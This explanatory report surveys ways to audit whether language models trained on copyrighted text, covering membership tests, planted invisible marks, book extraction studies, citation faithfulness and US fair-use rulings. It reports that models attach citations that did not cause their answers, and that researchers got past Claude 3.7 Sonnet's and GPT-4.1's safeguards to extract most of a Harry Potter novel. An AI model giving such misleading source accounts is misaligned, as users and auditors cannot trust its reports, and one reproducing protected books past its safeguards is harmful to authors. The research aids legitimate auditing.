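Once a developer replaces a text with a paraphrase, the original is, strictly speaking, no longer part of the training set. A membership test that finds nothing is then correct, but it doesn't help an author whose book the developer copied to make the paraphrase.

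### Testing for a whole collection

Paraphrasing may hide individual texts better than it hides the character of a large collection. In *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who fine-tunes a model on 7,000 patient-doctor conversations from an online clinic but claims to have used only conversations that ChatGPT made up.

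A standard membership test wrongly rated the made-up conversations as more likely to be training data than the clinic's conversations. Lower scores indicate likelier membership, and after paraphrasing, the made-up conversations averaged 0.115 and the clinic's averaged 0.411. The researchers attribute this to the simplicity of the made-up conversations, which makes them easier for any model to predict.

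One proposed method draws a large sample of text from the model and compares it, in both meaning and word choice, with the clinic's collection of conversations and with an independent collection. It reportedly identified the right source even when the developer had paraphrased the conversations or used one model to train another. Words typical of the clinic's data, such as "ChatDoctor" and "query", appeared repeatedly in the output.

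This kind of test could help a company with a large and distinctive archive, but it can't show that any particular document was in the training data. It also depends on a suitable comparison, since two clinics with similar patients and writing habits might be hard to tell apart. Huang, Wu and colleagues warn that the same method could help someone extract private data.

### Marks planted before publication

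Owners can get much better evidence if they prepare for an audit before they publish. Zhang and colleagues recommend planting a randomly chosen sequence in the text. The owner can then compare the model's response to that sequence with its responses to others that were equally likely to be chosen but weren't, which solves the problem of finding a fair comparison.

Copyright traps are an early form of this idea. The owner adds long, artificial sequences to a document, usually repeating them, and later tests whether the model has memorised them. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) point out that readers can see the traps and that the test requires the model's token probabilities, which ordinary chatbot users don't get. They also say that the original method gives no firm statistical guarantee against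 false accusations.

An alternative method marks documents with characters that computers store but don't display. Each mark has a cue and a reply, which software places in alternating parts of a document. A model trained on enough marked text tends to produce the reply when given the cue, so an auditor only needs to send the model text containing the cue and check the output for the reply.

The owner receives K possible marks from a trusted body, picks one at random and publishes documents that contain it, leaving the other marks unused. In the audit, the owner tests all K marks in the same documents and ranks them by how often the model produces the right reply. If the published mark ranks in the top k and the model produced its reply at least once, the owner claims that the developer used the documents.

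If the model has never trained on the marked documents, the published mark is no more likely to come first than any of the others. This gives a limit on false accusations:

false-positive rate ≤ k / K

If the owner publishes one of 100 marks and the test counts as positive only when that mark ranks first, the false-positive rate is at most 1%. The auditor doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the training data. A trusted body records the owner's choice in advance so that nobody can pick a convenient mark after seeing the results.

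Li, Eichler and colleagues tried this on two open models with about seven billion weights each, using blog posts, poems and news articles. In most cases, they marked 40 of the 1,000 documents used for fine-tuning. The method detected 29 of the 30 published marks, and the models never produced the reply for an unused mark in more than 100,000 attempts.

The method needs a fair number of marked documents. One of the models gave the right reply to only 3.9% of the cues when there were 30 marked news articles, compared with 77.2% when there were 50. An author with one short article could not rely on the method.

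The marks survived six standard programs for cleaning training data, but a developer who knows about the marks can delete the invisible characters. Thorough rewriting also removes them. In both cases the owner fails to detect real use, though the limit on false accusations still holds. But the method doesn't guard against someone copying a known mark into unrelated documents. The tests also covered only fine-tuning, and the signal may be much weaker for text in a large model's original training data.

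### Books recovered from models

Zhang and colleagues also accept extraction as sound evidence. If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage that the auditor hasn't supplied, the passage must be stored in the weights and can only have come from the training data.

The passage has to be long enough to rule out coincidence. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the usual minimum as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 32B reproduced 10-token continuations of Wikipedia text outside its training data about 24% as often as continuations of Wikipedia text inside it. The paper recommends using comparable text from outside the training data to measure how much a model can reproduce by prediction alone.

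In their study of open-weight models, Cooper and colleagues also ran their measurements on four books published after the Llama 3.1 models had finished training. Apart from a copyright notice and some popular quotations, the highest probability for any 50-token passage was around one in ten quadrillion, which is 13 orders of magnitude below their threshold for extraction. New books may differ from old ones in style, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

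The amount of text they could extract varied widely by book and model. Passages that met the threshold covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers also got this model to write out the whole 304-page book almost word for word. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49% in the same model, but only about 4% in DeepSeek V1 67B and 6% in Qwen 2.5 72B, which are similar in size.

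For most books, coverage was below 2%. One of these was *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Llama's developer, Meta. Its coverage was below 0.4% at every reported probability level, even though it was in Books3, a pirated collection that Meta is known to have used. Failing to extract a book is therefore not evidence that the developer left it out of the training data.

A successful extraction can also mislead an auditor about which copy the developer used. Cooper and colleagues tried to extract Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* from Phi 4, which had not been trained on whole copyrighted books. They recovered only widely copied quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. The seven largest models they tested had all memorised the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which contain lines that many websites quote.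 A publisher who recovered only those lines would have shown that the developer used some page that quotes the novel, but the developer may never have had the novel itself.

*Extracting books from production language models* extends this work to four commercial models of 2025. Its authors counted only passages of at least 100 words that were nearly identical to the book and in the right order. For the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered the following shares in their most successful runs:

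| Model | Share of the book recovered |
| --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 produced the text only after the researchers had got around their safeguards. The settings differed between models, so the figures don't give a fair ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced nearly all of one other copyrighted book and two public-domain books. However, most attempts to extract the study's eleven copyrighted books recovered no more than 10% of the book. The researchers had also chosen mainly books they expected models to have memorised.

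The developers had not disclosed their training data, so the claim that it included these texts rests on the length and accuracy of the recovered passages. That evidence seems strong enough here, since a model would not produce thousands of words of an existing novel by chance. The claim covers only the recovered passages, except in the four cases where nearly the whole book was recovered.

A later study has caused a dispute about how to count recovered text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) tested 81 books on three models and reported that up to 85–90% of a book could be recovered. Cooper, who worked on both earlier book studies, objects that this figure includes matches of only five words and that the test itself may have supplied some of the wording. The study did not run the same measurement on books the models could not have seen.

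In one of the study's own comparisons, the measure reached 19.4% for *The Handmaid's Tale* under conditions the study describes as "near-zero extraction". Cooper accepts that the study also recovered some long passages, the longest around 460 words, and those are much better evidence than the headline percentage. The distinction matters in practice because people involved in copyright lawsuits have asked Cooper about using the study as evidence.

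### Access and answers

The methods differ both in what they require and in which of the three audit questions they can answer: membership, dependence and reproduction.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Membership | Dependence | Reproduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching words | Training data and the output | Yes, for matching text | No | Yes, for exact wording |
| Influence estimates | Training data, weights and a great deal of computing | Already known | An estimate | No |
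| Ranking sources | Candidate documents, and the weights for the best results | Already known | No, only support | No |
| Membership inference | The text and usually token probabilities | Weak evidence | No | No |
| Collection test | The owner's collection, an independent one and model output | For the collection as a whole | No | No |
| Planted marks | Marks in place before publication, and model output | Yes, for a marked collection | No | No |
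| Extraction | A copy of the work, and the weights or model output | Yes, for the recovered passages | On some copy of the text | Yes |

Extraction comes closest to answering all three. A model is very unlikely to produce a hundred words of a novel unless its training data contained them, so the output depends on some copy of the passage, though perhaps not on any particular one. But the method works best for famous books. A novelist whose obscure book is already on sale can't plant marks in the copies people have bought, and will probably recover very little of the text from a model. The novelist's best evidence of membership is the training data itself, but seeing it usually requires the developer to disclose it or a court to order its inspection.

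## What a source citation proves in a copyright audit

Huang and colleagues suggest that citations would make it easier to audit whether a model relies on protected material. They also make the stronger claim that when a model trained with active indexing produces a document's title, the title is evidence both that the document supports the answer and that training on the document contributed to it. Their results support only part of this. A citation can help show that a work was in the training data and can lead an auditor to text that the output may have copied, but it is poor evidence that the output depended on the work.

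### Membership and the list of titles

Constrained decoding limits citations to a list of training documents, so every citation names a real one, even when the citation is a guess. If asked about a football match that never took place, the model could still cite a real newspaper article. The list itself proves that a document was in the training data, so an auditor who has it doesn't need the model's citations. The list may be very valuable because it is the developer's own record of what it trained on.

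Even a correct title doesn't show that the model trained on the document's text. Huang and colleagues gave trivia questions to a one-billion-weight model that had no extra training on documents and their titles. It answered only 34.7% of the questions correctly, but 59.6% of its citations were right. Apparently, it could often guess which Wikipedia article contained an answer it didn't know.

A high success rate across many documents with less obvious titles is better evidence. Active indexing raised citation precision on scientific papers from almost nothing to 32.6%, which luck can't explain, so the model must have trained on text that connects the papers' findings with their titles. In a real audit, however, that text might be a press release or a review article that describes and cites the paper.

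### Support and cause

A document can support an answer without having caused it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on it. They tested a system that retrieves documents and found that up to 57% of its citations were unfaithful. The model seemed to take the answer from its weights and then attach a passage that supported it.

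Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model and a better control. The model answered questions from five retrieved passages and cited one passage for each sentence. The researchers then copied four words from a sentence of the answer into a passage the model had not cited for that sentence, and ran the model again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers copied four words from that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

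Between 9% and 15% of citations moved in this way on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% did on a set based on web pages. Three models that other teams had trained further by rewarding correct answers were no more faithful than the model they started from.

For this test, a researcher only has to edit a retrieved passage and run the model again. With intrinsic citation, the document's influence is already in the weights, so the equivalent test would be to remove the document and retrain the model. This makes the rate of unfaithful citations much harder to measure.

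Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared training text that supports an answer with training text that influences it. They gave a trained model with eight billion weights one more training step on a single sentence, then measured how much more probable the right answer to a question had become. Sentences that stated the fact raised the probability by 0.52% on average. Sentences chosen by the researchers' method of estimating influence raised it by 0.90%, although many of them didn't state the fact. When the question was which country the Munich Symphony Orchestra came from, the method ranked a text about a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra as most influential.

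One extra step at the end of training is an imperfect test of influence, since a text that taught the model a fact early on may have little effect when the model sees it again. Chang and colleagues also found that influence and support aligned more closely as models grew. Their largest model was small by current standards, so the gap may be narrower in today's larger models.

Training a model to cite does not close the gap between a document that supports a fact and the document the model learned it from, because the training rewards the model for naming a supporting document. In active indexing, the software picks the related passages for each fact-to-source question at random from the ten best matches. If several documents contain the same fact, chance partly decides which title goes into the training material. The model then learns to produce that title, regardless of where it learned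 the fact.

### One fact in five articles

Suppose a town closes its only bridge on 3 March. Publisher A breaks the story and later runs a follow-up. Publisher B runs two articles based on A's report, and Publisher C runs one. All five articles give the date, and a developer trains a model on all of them. The table uses invented numbers to show how likely the model might be to give the right date if the developer had left out some of the articles.

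| Articles left out of training | Chance of the right date |
| --- | --- |
| None | 90% |
| Any one | 89% |
| Both of Publisher A's | 87% |
| All five | 5% |

The model's answer depends heavily on the five articles together but hardly at all on any one of them. Suppose the model gives the date and cites B's second article. The citation is correct in the ordinary sense, because the article contains the date. A benchmark that drew its question from A's first report and accepted only that report would mark the citation wrong. Neither result would show which article the model learned the date from. Only B would have a citation to point to, even though A's reporters discovered the closure.

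Well-known facts appear in more documents than obscure ones. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes attempts to make models forget the claims of particular papers. Claims from papers with few citations were easier to remove, which the study links to the broader presence of highly cited papers in training data. An author whose finding has become common knowledge would therefore struggle to show that an answer depended on the original paper.

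### Wrong citations that look right

Huang and colleagues published examples of their models' mistakes, including one model's answer to why online communities crumble as they become popular. The answer received full marks for correctness. It made five points, with a citation after each. Three of the citations were to an article about the far right in Canada, one was to an article about online privacy, and one was to a *WIRED* article about hate speech on Reddit. None of them supported the point it was attached to, but if *WIRED*'s publisher were counting citations, it would still include the one to its article.

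Other errors are harder to spot. When asked how Boston was dealing with unequal access to communications technology, the model answered that the city was providing subsidised smartphones and free workshops, and it cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure". The title sounds right, but the document doesn't support the claim. The question came from a different document, "Boston's Infrastructure Development Initiatives: Paving the Way Forward". Huang and colleagues call this kind of mistake a "title lure". The citation in the Copenhagen basketball example was a similar near miss.

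A model can also cite the right document but give a wrong answer, as happened in 6.2% of the examples in a test on invented documents.

Some answers have no such problems. When asked how scientists could be sure they had found the remains of Richard III, a model gave five citations to four documents, and all five supported the text. But these citations look just like the ones in the answer about online communities, so an auditor has to open every cited document to find out which citations support the text.

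### A thousand citations to one publisher

Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 citations to one publisher's scientific papers, from a model with the 32.6% precision that Huang and colleagues measured:

1,000 × 0.326 = 326 citations that name the right paper

1,000 − 326 = 674 that do not

If the citations were independent of one another, the number of correct ones would usually fall between about 297 and 355. A bigger uncertainty is that the average may not apply to this publisher. If its papers have broad titles that the model tends to cite when it guesses, far fewer than 326 of the citations may be correct.

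If the list of training documents is reliable, all 1,000 citations name papers that the developer trained on, though they may name the same few papers many times. The 326 correct citations also show that the model connects findings in the publisher's papers with their titles. They don't show that 326 answers depended on those papers, or that any answer reproduced a sentence from them. A lawyer who told a court that the model had relied on the publisher's work 1,000 times would badly overstate the evidence. The auditor can't tell which 326 citations are correct until someone checks the papers.

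The benchmark accepts only the paper that the question came from, so it may also undercount the citations that support the answer. If another 7% of the citations named a different paper that supported the answer, as in the test on invented documents, about 70 more would count. The true number could be higher because real papers often repeat one another's findings. But if the model cited the right paper and gave a wrong answer in 6.2% of cases, about 62 citations would be to papers that don't support the answer. Both rates come from a model trained only on invented documents, so they are a rough guide at best.

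### Who decides what the model can cite

The developer chooses which documents get identifiers. Covering all of them would create records that its opponents could use in court, so it has a reason to cover the works it has licensed and leave out those whose use it may have to defend. After training, it can also stop the model from citing a title by removing that title from the list of permitted citations.

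Leaving documents out can also create misleading evidence. Suppose the developer in the bridge example has a licence from Publisher B but not from A or C, and gives identifiers only to B's articles. The model can then cite only B's articles for the closure. Readers may conclude that the model relies on licensed journalism, even if it learned the date from A.

The absence of citations therefore proves little about membership. In Huang and colleagues' test on scientific papers, the model cited the right paper for 33.6% of the questions. If a publisher's papers all had identifiers and the model did equally well on them, it would fail on ten independent questions in a row less than 2% of the time:

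(1 − 0.336)¹⁰ ≈ 0.017

Ten failures would thus be good evidence that the papers had no identifiers. But they could still have been in the training data.

A law or licence could require the developer to give every training document an identifier. To enforce this, an inspector would have to compare the identifiers with a complete record of the training data, and that record would already show, without any citations, whether a document was used in training. Citations would still help people outside the inspection find the articles they want to compare with an answer.

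The developer could also deposit a sealed record of its training data with a trusted body before releasing the model, for a court to open if there is a dispute. This would stop the developer from quietly deleting entries after someone sues, but it wouldn't reveal that the developer had left a book out of the record.

A third possibility is for an auditor to publish invented articles on websites that the developer is likely to copy, then question the finished model about them. Since the invented facts would appear nowhere else, a series of correct answers would show that the developer had trained on the articles. If the model kept citing other documents for those facts, the auditor would have good reason to suspect that the articles had no identifiers. The same test would give an error rate for documents that do have identifiers. But a developer might recognise the test articles and treat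 them specially, and an auditor can't easily plant anything in a pirate archive.

### Ownership, copying and similarity

In the United States, a copyright plaintiff must own a valid copyright and prove that the defendant copied original expression from the work. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) explains that plaintiffs prove copying by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. According to *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026), access is usually circumstantial evidence of copying, and courts occasionally infer access from a "striking similarity" between the works.

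A citation is most useful for proving access. It doesn't establish ownership, because a title doesn't show whether the copyright belongs to the publisher, a freelance writer or a news agency. To judge similarity, an auditor still has to compare the output with the cited text, which may be the wrong one. A model could repeat a paragraph from one source's report on a bridge and cite another source.

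More citations don't make up for a lack of similarity. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* notes that an American court in 2020 rejected the "inverse ratio" rule, under which a claimant with stronger proof of access needed to show less similarity.

In a claim about training, the alleged copy is the one the developer made when it collected the data. A copy of the whole article would clearly be similar to the original, so the main factual question is whether the article was in the training data. A citation backed by the developer's own list could be strong evidence that it was, though the court would still have to decide whether the copying was lawful.

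Infringement law doesn't require proof of dependence as an audit defines it. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a test under which an output depends on a work if the model could not produce it without that work in its training data. The paper presents the test as a complement to existing copyright law and says it departs from current standards. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* accepts a related criticism by the scholars Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann that defendants can't escape liability by showing they would otherwise have copied the same text from somewhere else.

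This helps Publisher A if B quoted a distinctive paragraph of A's report in full and the model reproduces that paragraph. The developer couldn't defend itself by retraining the model without A's report and showing that the paragraph still appears. So the difficulty of proving that an output depends on one document is less of an obstacle to an infringement claim than it first seems.

### Citations as expert evidence

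A judge would still have to admit the citations as evidence. Ertan and colleagues cite *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the 1993 Supreme Court decision that made reliability central to the admission of scientific evidence in federal courts. They argue that technical evidence of training use must also withstand manipulation by the accused developer and be understandable to non-experts. Citations are easy to understand, but a juror may mistake them for ordinary footnotes. The accused developer could also easily manipulate them if it built the system that produces them.

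Stone's *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI-Generated Courtroom Evidence* summarises the American test for expert testimony. The testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data and come from reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. A precision figure measured on a research model would hardly meet that test in an audit of a different model and a different publisher's papers.

An expert could estimate the share of correct citations much better by drawing 200 of the 1,000 citations at random and reading the cited papers. The estimate would be accurate to within about six percentage points, and the expert would check directly whether each paper supports the answer instead of relying on the benchmark's strict rule.

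The proposed Rule 707 would apply the same test to machine-generated evidence. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reviewed the proposal on 7 May (Furman, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026). It decided not to advance the proposal, and no version could take effect for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Justice Department thought the rule unnecessary because Rule 702 on expert testimony already covered such evidence. For now, a claimant's safest course is probably to have a human expert present the citations and explain their error rate.

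Courts may often have better evidence than a model's source citation. Ertan and colleagues point out that the 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case about training on books, relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions. The court didn't consider any technical analysis of the model's behaviour.

### Paying authors by citation

Citation counts might be more useful for dividing money among creators. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, argue that creators will contribute less new work if they get nothing from its use in language models. Attribution could give them an incentive to continue, partly by building their reputations. A flat licence fee can't do that, because people can become known as experts only if readers see their names.

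A payment scheme doesn't have to meet the standards of a lawsuit. Publishers and a developer could agree on a payment for each citation, whether or not the cited article caused the answer. The counts would be easy to understand, and random errors would largely cancel out over millions of answers.

Systematic errors would not average out. A publisher with broad, inviting titles would earn money from citations that the titles alone attracted, and others would soon learn to write titles like that. In the bridge example, B could collect every payment for an answer that depends just as much on A and C. Paying for measured dependence can instead pay too little. Together, the five articles raise the chance of a right answer by 85 percentage points, but removing any one of them lowers it by only one point. If each article were paid only for the drop caused by its own removal, the five would share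 payment for five points out of 85.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, studied a similar problem in music. They propose that a creator's contract should depend on how accurately the developer can measure the creator's contribution:

royalty rate = informativeness ÷ risk aversion

Each creator receives a fixed fee plus a share of the revenue attributed to them. This share is the rate, which the formula limits to between 0 and 1. Informativeness measures how closely the attribution scores follow the true contribution, and is normally 0 if the scores are pure noise and 1 if they are perfect. Risk aversion is higher for creators who prefer a steady income.

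The researchers measured each catalogue's true contribution by training a music model on the catalogues of 22 artists, then retraining it 22 times with a different catalogue left out each time. They compared these contributions with scores from two methods of estimating influence. At most one of the 22 catalogues had scores accurate enough for royalties to work better than a fixed fee. Informativeness was only about 0.05 for a typical creator, so the royalty rate would be around 2.4% with a risk aversion of 2.

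The two methods ranked the creators about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of roughly 1,000. A developer's choice of method could therefore lead to very different payments. Citation counts could be an even worse basis for payment because they aren't designed to measure contribution. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which deals with image-generating and similar models, warns that attribution scores alone do not establish copying or a right to compensation.

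Zhang, Jiang and colleagues show that creators who report their own scores can gain by making them look steadier than they are, and that no contract of the kind they study can prevent this. They recommend that an outside auditor, a royalty collection society or a regulator oversee the measurements. A scheme that paid publishers by citation would need the same oversight of the developer, because the developer would otherwise decide which publishers the model could cite and so which ones the developer had to pay.

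## Whether training on protected text is lawful, and what provenance can decide

A developer can admit that it trained a model on a novel and still win in court, because copyright law allows some copying without permission. In the United States, developers rely on fair use, a general defence that judges apply case by case. The European Union has specific exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. Provenance evidence can help show that a developer copied a work, but several leading cases depended on other facts, such as where the developer got its copy or whether its product competed with the original.

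### The four factors of fair use

American judges weigh four factors together, and no single one is decisive, as Reed Smith's *When Standards Become Law, Fair Use Kicks In* explains.

| Factor | What the judge considers | What provenance can contribute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose of the use | Whether the copying serves a new purpose or the same one as the original | Very little, since the developer's plans and products are better evidence |
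| Nature of the work | Whether it is creative or factual | The identity of the work, which the judge can then read |
| Amount used | How much the developer copied, and how much of that reaches the public | Training records for the copying, recovered text for what reaches the public |
| Effect on the market | Whether the use harms the market for the work | Signs that the output replaces the original, but not lost sales |

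Lawyers call a use with a new purpose "transformative". The more transformative the use, the less weight judges tend to give the other factors, including whether the defendant makes money from it.

### Pirated copies and flooded markets

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within two days of each other in June 2025 on whether training language models on copyrighted books was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries, and later bought and scanned millions of printed ones. Judge William Alsup held that training on the books was fair use, and so was scanning the purchased books, because scanning only replaced paper copies with digital ones. But he held that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library out of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed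 to settle the case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book.

The decisive fact in *Bartz* was how Anthropic acquired its copies, which a source citation can't show. Alsup's ruling on the library also covered pirated books that Anthropic never used for training, and that a model therefore can't cite.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, 13 authors sued over Meta's Llama models. Meta had also taken books from pirate libraries, but Judge Vince Chhabria considered the downloads together with their purpose, which was training. He ruled for Meta on the training and left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed books while downloading them through a file-sharing network.

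Arguing that Llama reproduced their books didn't help the authors much, because Meta's expert could get no more than 50 words of any of them out of the model. Consistent with this, Cooper and colleagues later found that very little of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* was recoverable.

Chhabria was more interested in market dilution, the theory that a model can produce so many books that human authors sell fewer of theirs, even if none of the output copies a sentence. He thought this harm would often defeat a fair use defence, so developers would generally have to pay for training material. Meta won because the authors suing it had barely argued the point and had no real evidence for it. Alsup had rejected the same complaint two days earlier, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works.

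To prove market dilution, an author would need sales figures and a way to separate the model's effect from other influences on book sales. Provenance might matter if the developer replied that a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books would have diluted the market just as much. That is a claim about dependence on the whole body of copyrighted books, which could be tested by training a second model without them, but not by counting the first model's citations.

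Both judges refused to treat lost fees for training licences as market harm. Chhabria considered that argument circular, because a developer owes the fees only if training isn't fair use.

### A legal search engine

The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), three judges of the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, held on 29 September that copyright protected Thomson Reuters's material and that Ross had not made fair use of it.

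Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court decisions. Its editors write headnotes, short statements of the legal points in each decision. Ross, a start-up, wanted to answer plain-language legal questions with passages from about ten million judicial opinions, which nobody owns. To train its system, it hired a company that wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passages were usually the ones that Westlaw had linked to those headnotes, so the editors' work in effect supplied the correct answers to those questions.

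Ross argued that it had used the headnotes only to train its system and never showed them to customers. The judges considered the training an intermediate step towards a competing product and called the use "minimally transformative at best", as TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports. Ross had advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched to it.

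Provenance evidence mattered earlier in the case. Judge Stephanos Bibas, who heard the case in the lower court, examined 2,830 headnotes that Ross's own expert had linked to questions in the memos. For 2,243 of them, the question was so close to the headnote, and so unlike the judicial opinion, that he considered the copying beyond reasonable dispute. This evidence came from comparing texts in the training material. Testing the product would not have revealed the copying, because it could only display passages from judicial opinions. By the time of the appeal, Ross no longer disputed the copying.

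The lower court's February 2025 decision was the first by an American court on whether using copyrighted works to train AI is fair use, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not*. Bibas counted harm to a potential market for AI training data against Ross. The two San Francisco judges later refused to consider this kind of harm. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm that advises clients on AI, expected Bibas's treatment of market effects to influence other courts.

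The reach of the appeal ruling is disputed. The judges stressed that Ross's system was not generative, meaning it produced no new text. *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) adds that headnotes are less creative than most of the works in other AI lawsuits and that Ross competed more directly with the owner. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expected parties to test the reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately.

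Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) opposes the ruling and argues that the court misapplied merger, the doctrine that copyright can't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. There may be few accurate ways to state a rule of law in one sentence.

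The ruling seems most useful to owners whose works serve the same purpose as the developer's product. A publisher of medical reference books might have a good argument against a chatbot sold to doctors. A novelist would find it harder to rely on the ruling against a model that people mainly use to write software.

### The news publishers and OpenAI

The *New York Times*, the *Daily News*, The Intercept and other news publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft in federal court in Manhattan. Both sides have asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment, a decision without a trial on points where the important facts are not in dispute. He had not ruled by 2 November 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The Third Circuit's decision doesn't bind him because New York is in a different circuit.

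PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises the publishers' brief of 23 October. The publishers argue that OpenAI copied whole articles for their original purpose, to deliver news to readers. They say this applies both to training and to the articles a chatbot fetches to answer a question. They also argue that the defendants bear the burden of proof on market harm.

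In its 2023 decision on Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince, the Supreme Court required a justification for copying when the new use has much the same purpose as the original. The publishers say the developers had none, because the developers' own experts admit that the models didn't need news articles to learn to generalise. Evidence that a model depends heavily on a publisher's work could therefore help the publisher argue that the work is valuable, or help the developer argue that it had a good reason to copy.

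OpenAI filed its own brief the same day. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), the company relies on *Bartz* and *Kadrey* to argue that training was transformative, and says *Ross* was a different kind of case. It accuses the publishers of confusing training with web browsing, the separate feature that lets ChatGPT discuss current events. Its expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions in a sample of 20 million conversations, or about one per 830,000 conversations.

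That figure is good evidence that ordinary users seldom get a copied article. It doesn't measure how much the models have memorised, because people rarely ask a chatbot to reproduce newspaper articles. The sample also can't show which articles OpenAI used for training.

The parties also disagree about how OpenAI obtained the articles. OpenAI says it used data from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that archives web pages, and that Common Crawl had its own policy on robots.txt, the file that lists which parts of a website automated visitors should not access. OpenAI also says it filtered out the publishers' domains and didn't bypass paywalls. Even a perfect domain filter would miss copies of the articles on other sites.

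The publishers reply that copyright isn't an "opt out" regime, and that in any case they objected through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing. They also claim that OpenAI designed its text-extraction software to remove copyright management information, such as the author's name and the copyright notice. American law forbids removing this information in some circumstances. Removing it would also make it harder for a model to learn who wrote what, and source-aware training puts this information back.

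Membership is worth a great deal of money here because the publishers want damages for each article. They assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo. The usual statutory minimum is $750 per work, so if they won on every one:

10,800,000 × $750 = $8.1 billion

OpenAI disputes damages on this basis, as well as the ownership and registration of millions of the articles. To calculate these damages, the court would need a reliable list of the copied articles, which a model's citations can't provide.

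The US government supported OpenAI in a brief filed on 1 September. Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) reports that the brief is advisory and appears to be the government's first in the lawsuits over AI training. The Intercept, one of the plaintiffs, published the full text in *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026).

The government distinguishes between collecting text, training on it and producing output, and argues that a court must judge each use separately. It addresses only training, which it considers "exceedingly transformative". Training alone shows nothing to the public, so the government argues that it can't replace anybody's article and that it matters little whether the developer copied whole works. A publisher could still sue over an output that reproduced its text.

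If Stein accepts this approach, evidence of reproduction will matter for claims about output but hardly for claims about training. Even a model that could reproduce hundreds of articles might have been trained on them lawfully. The approach is difficult to reconcile with the Third Circuit's decision four weeks later, which judged the training by the product it served. Ross had told that court about the government's brief, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, which follows the lawsuits, in *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (2026).

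The government also calls Chhabria's dilution theory "deeply flawed". It argues that copyright doesn't protect a genre, so an author can't complain of competition from works that copy no protected expression. It gives the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. The government says that by Chhabria's logic, Didion would have owed Hemingway something for every book she wrote afterward.

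The example shows a difficulty with holding a learner liable for original work, but it leaves out scale, the main reason for Chhabria's theory. Didion couldn't write enough to flood the market for Hemingway's books, whereas a model's users can produce any number of novels. The US Copyright Office appeared to endorse a similar theory in a May 2025 report. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* discusses that report alongside the brief. Shira Perlmutter, who headed the office at the time, is challenging her removal, and the government argues that the court owes her view no deference.

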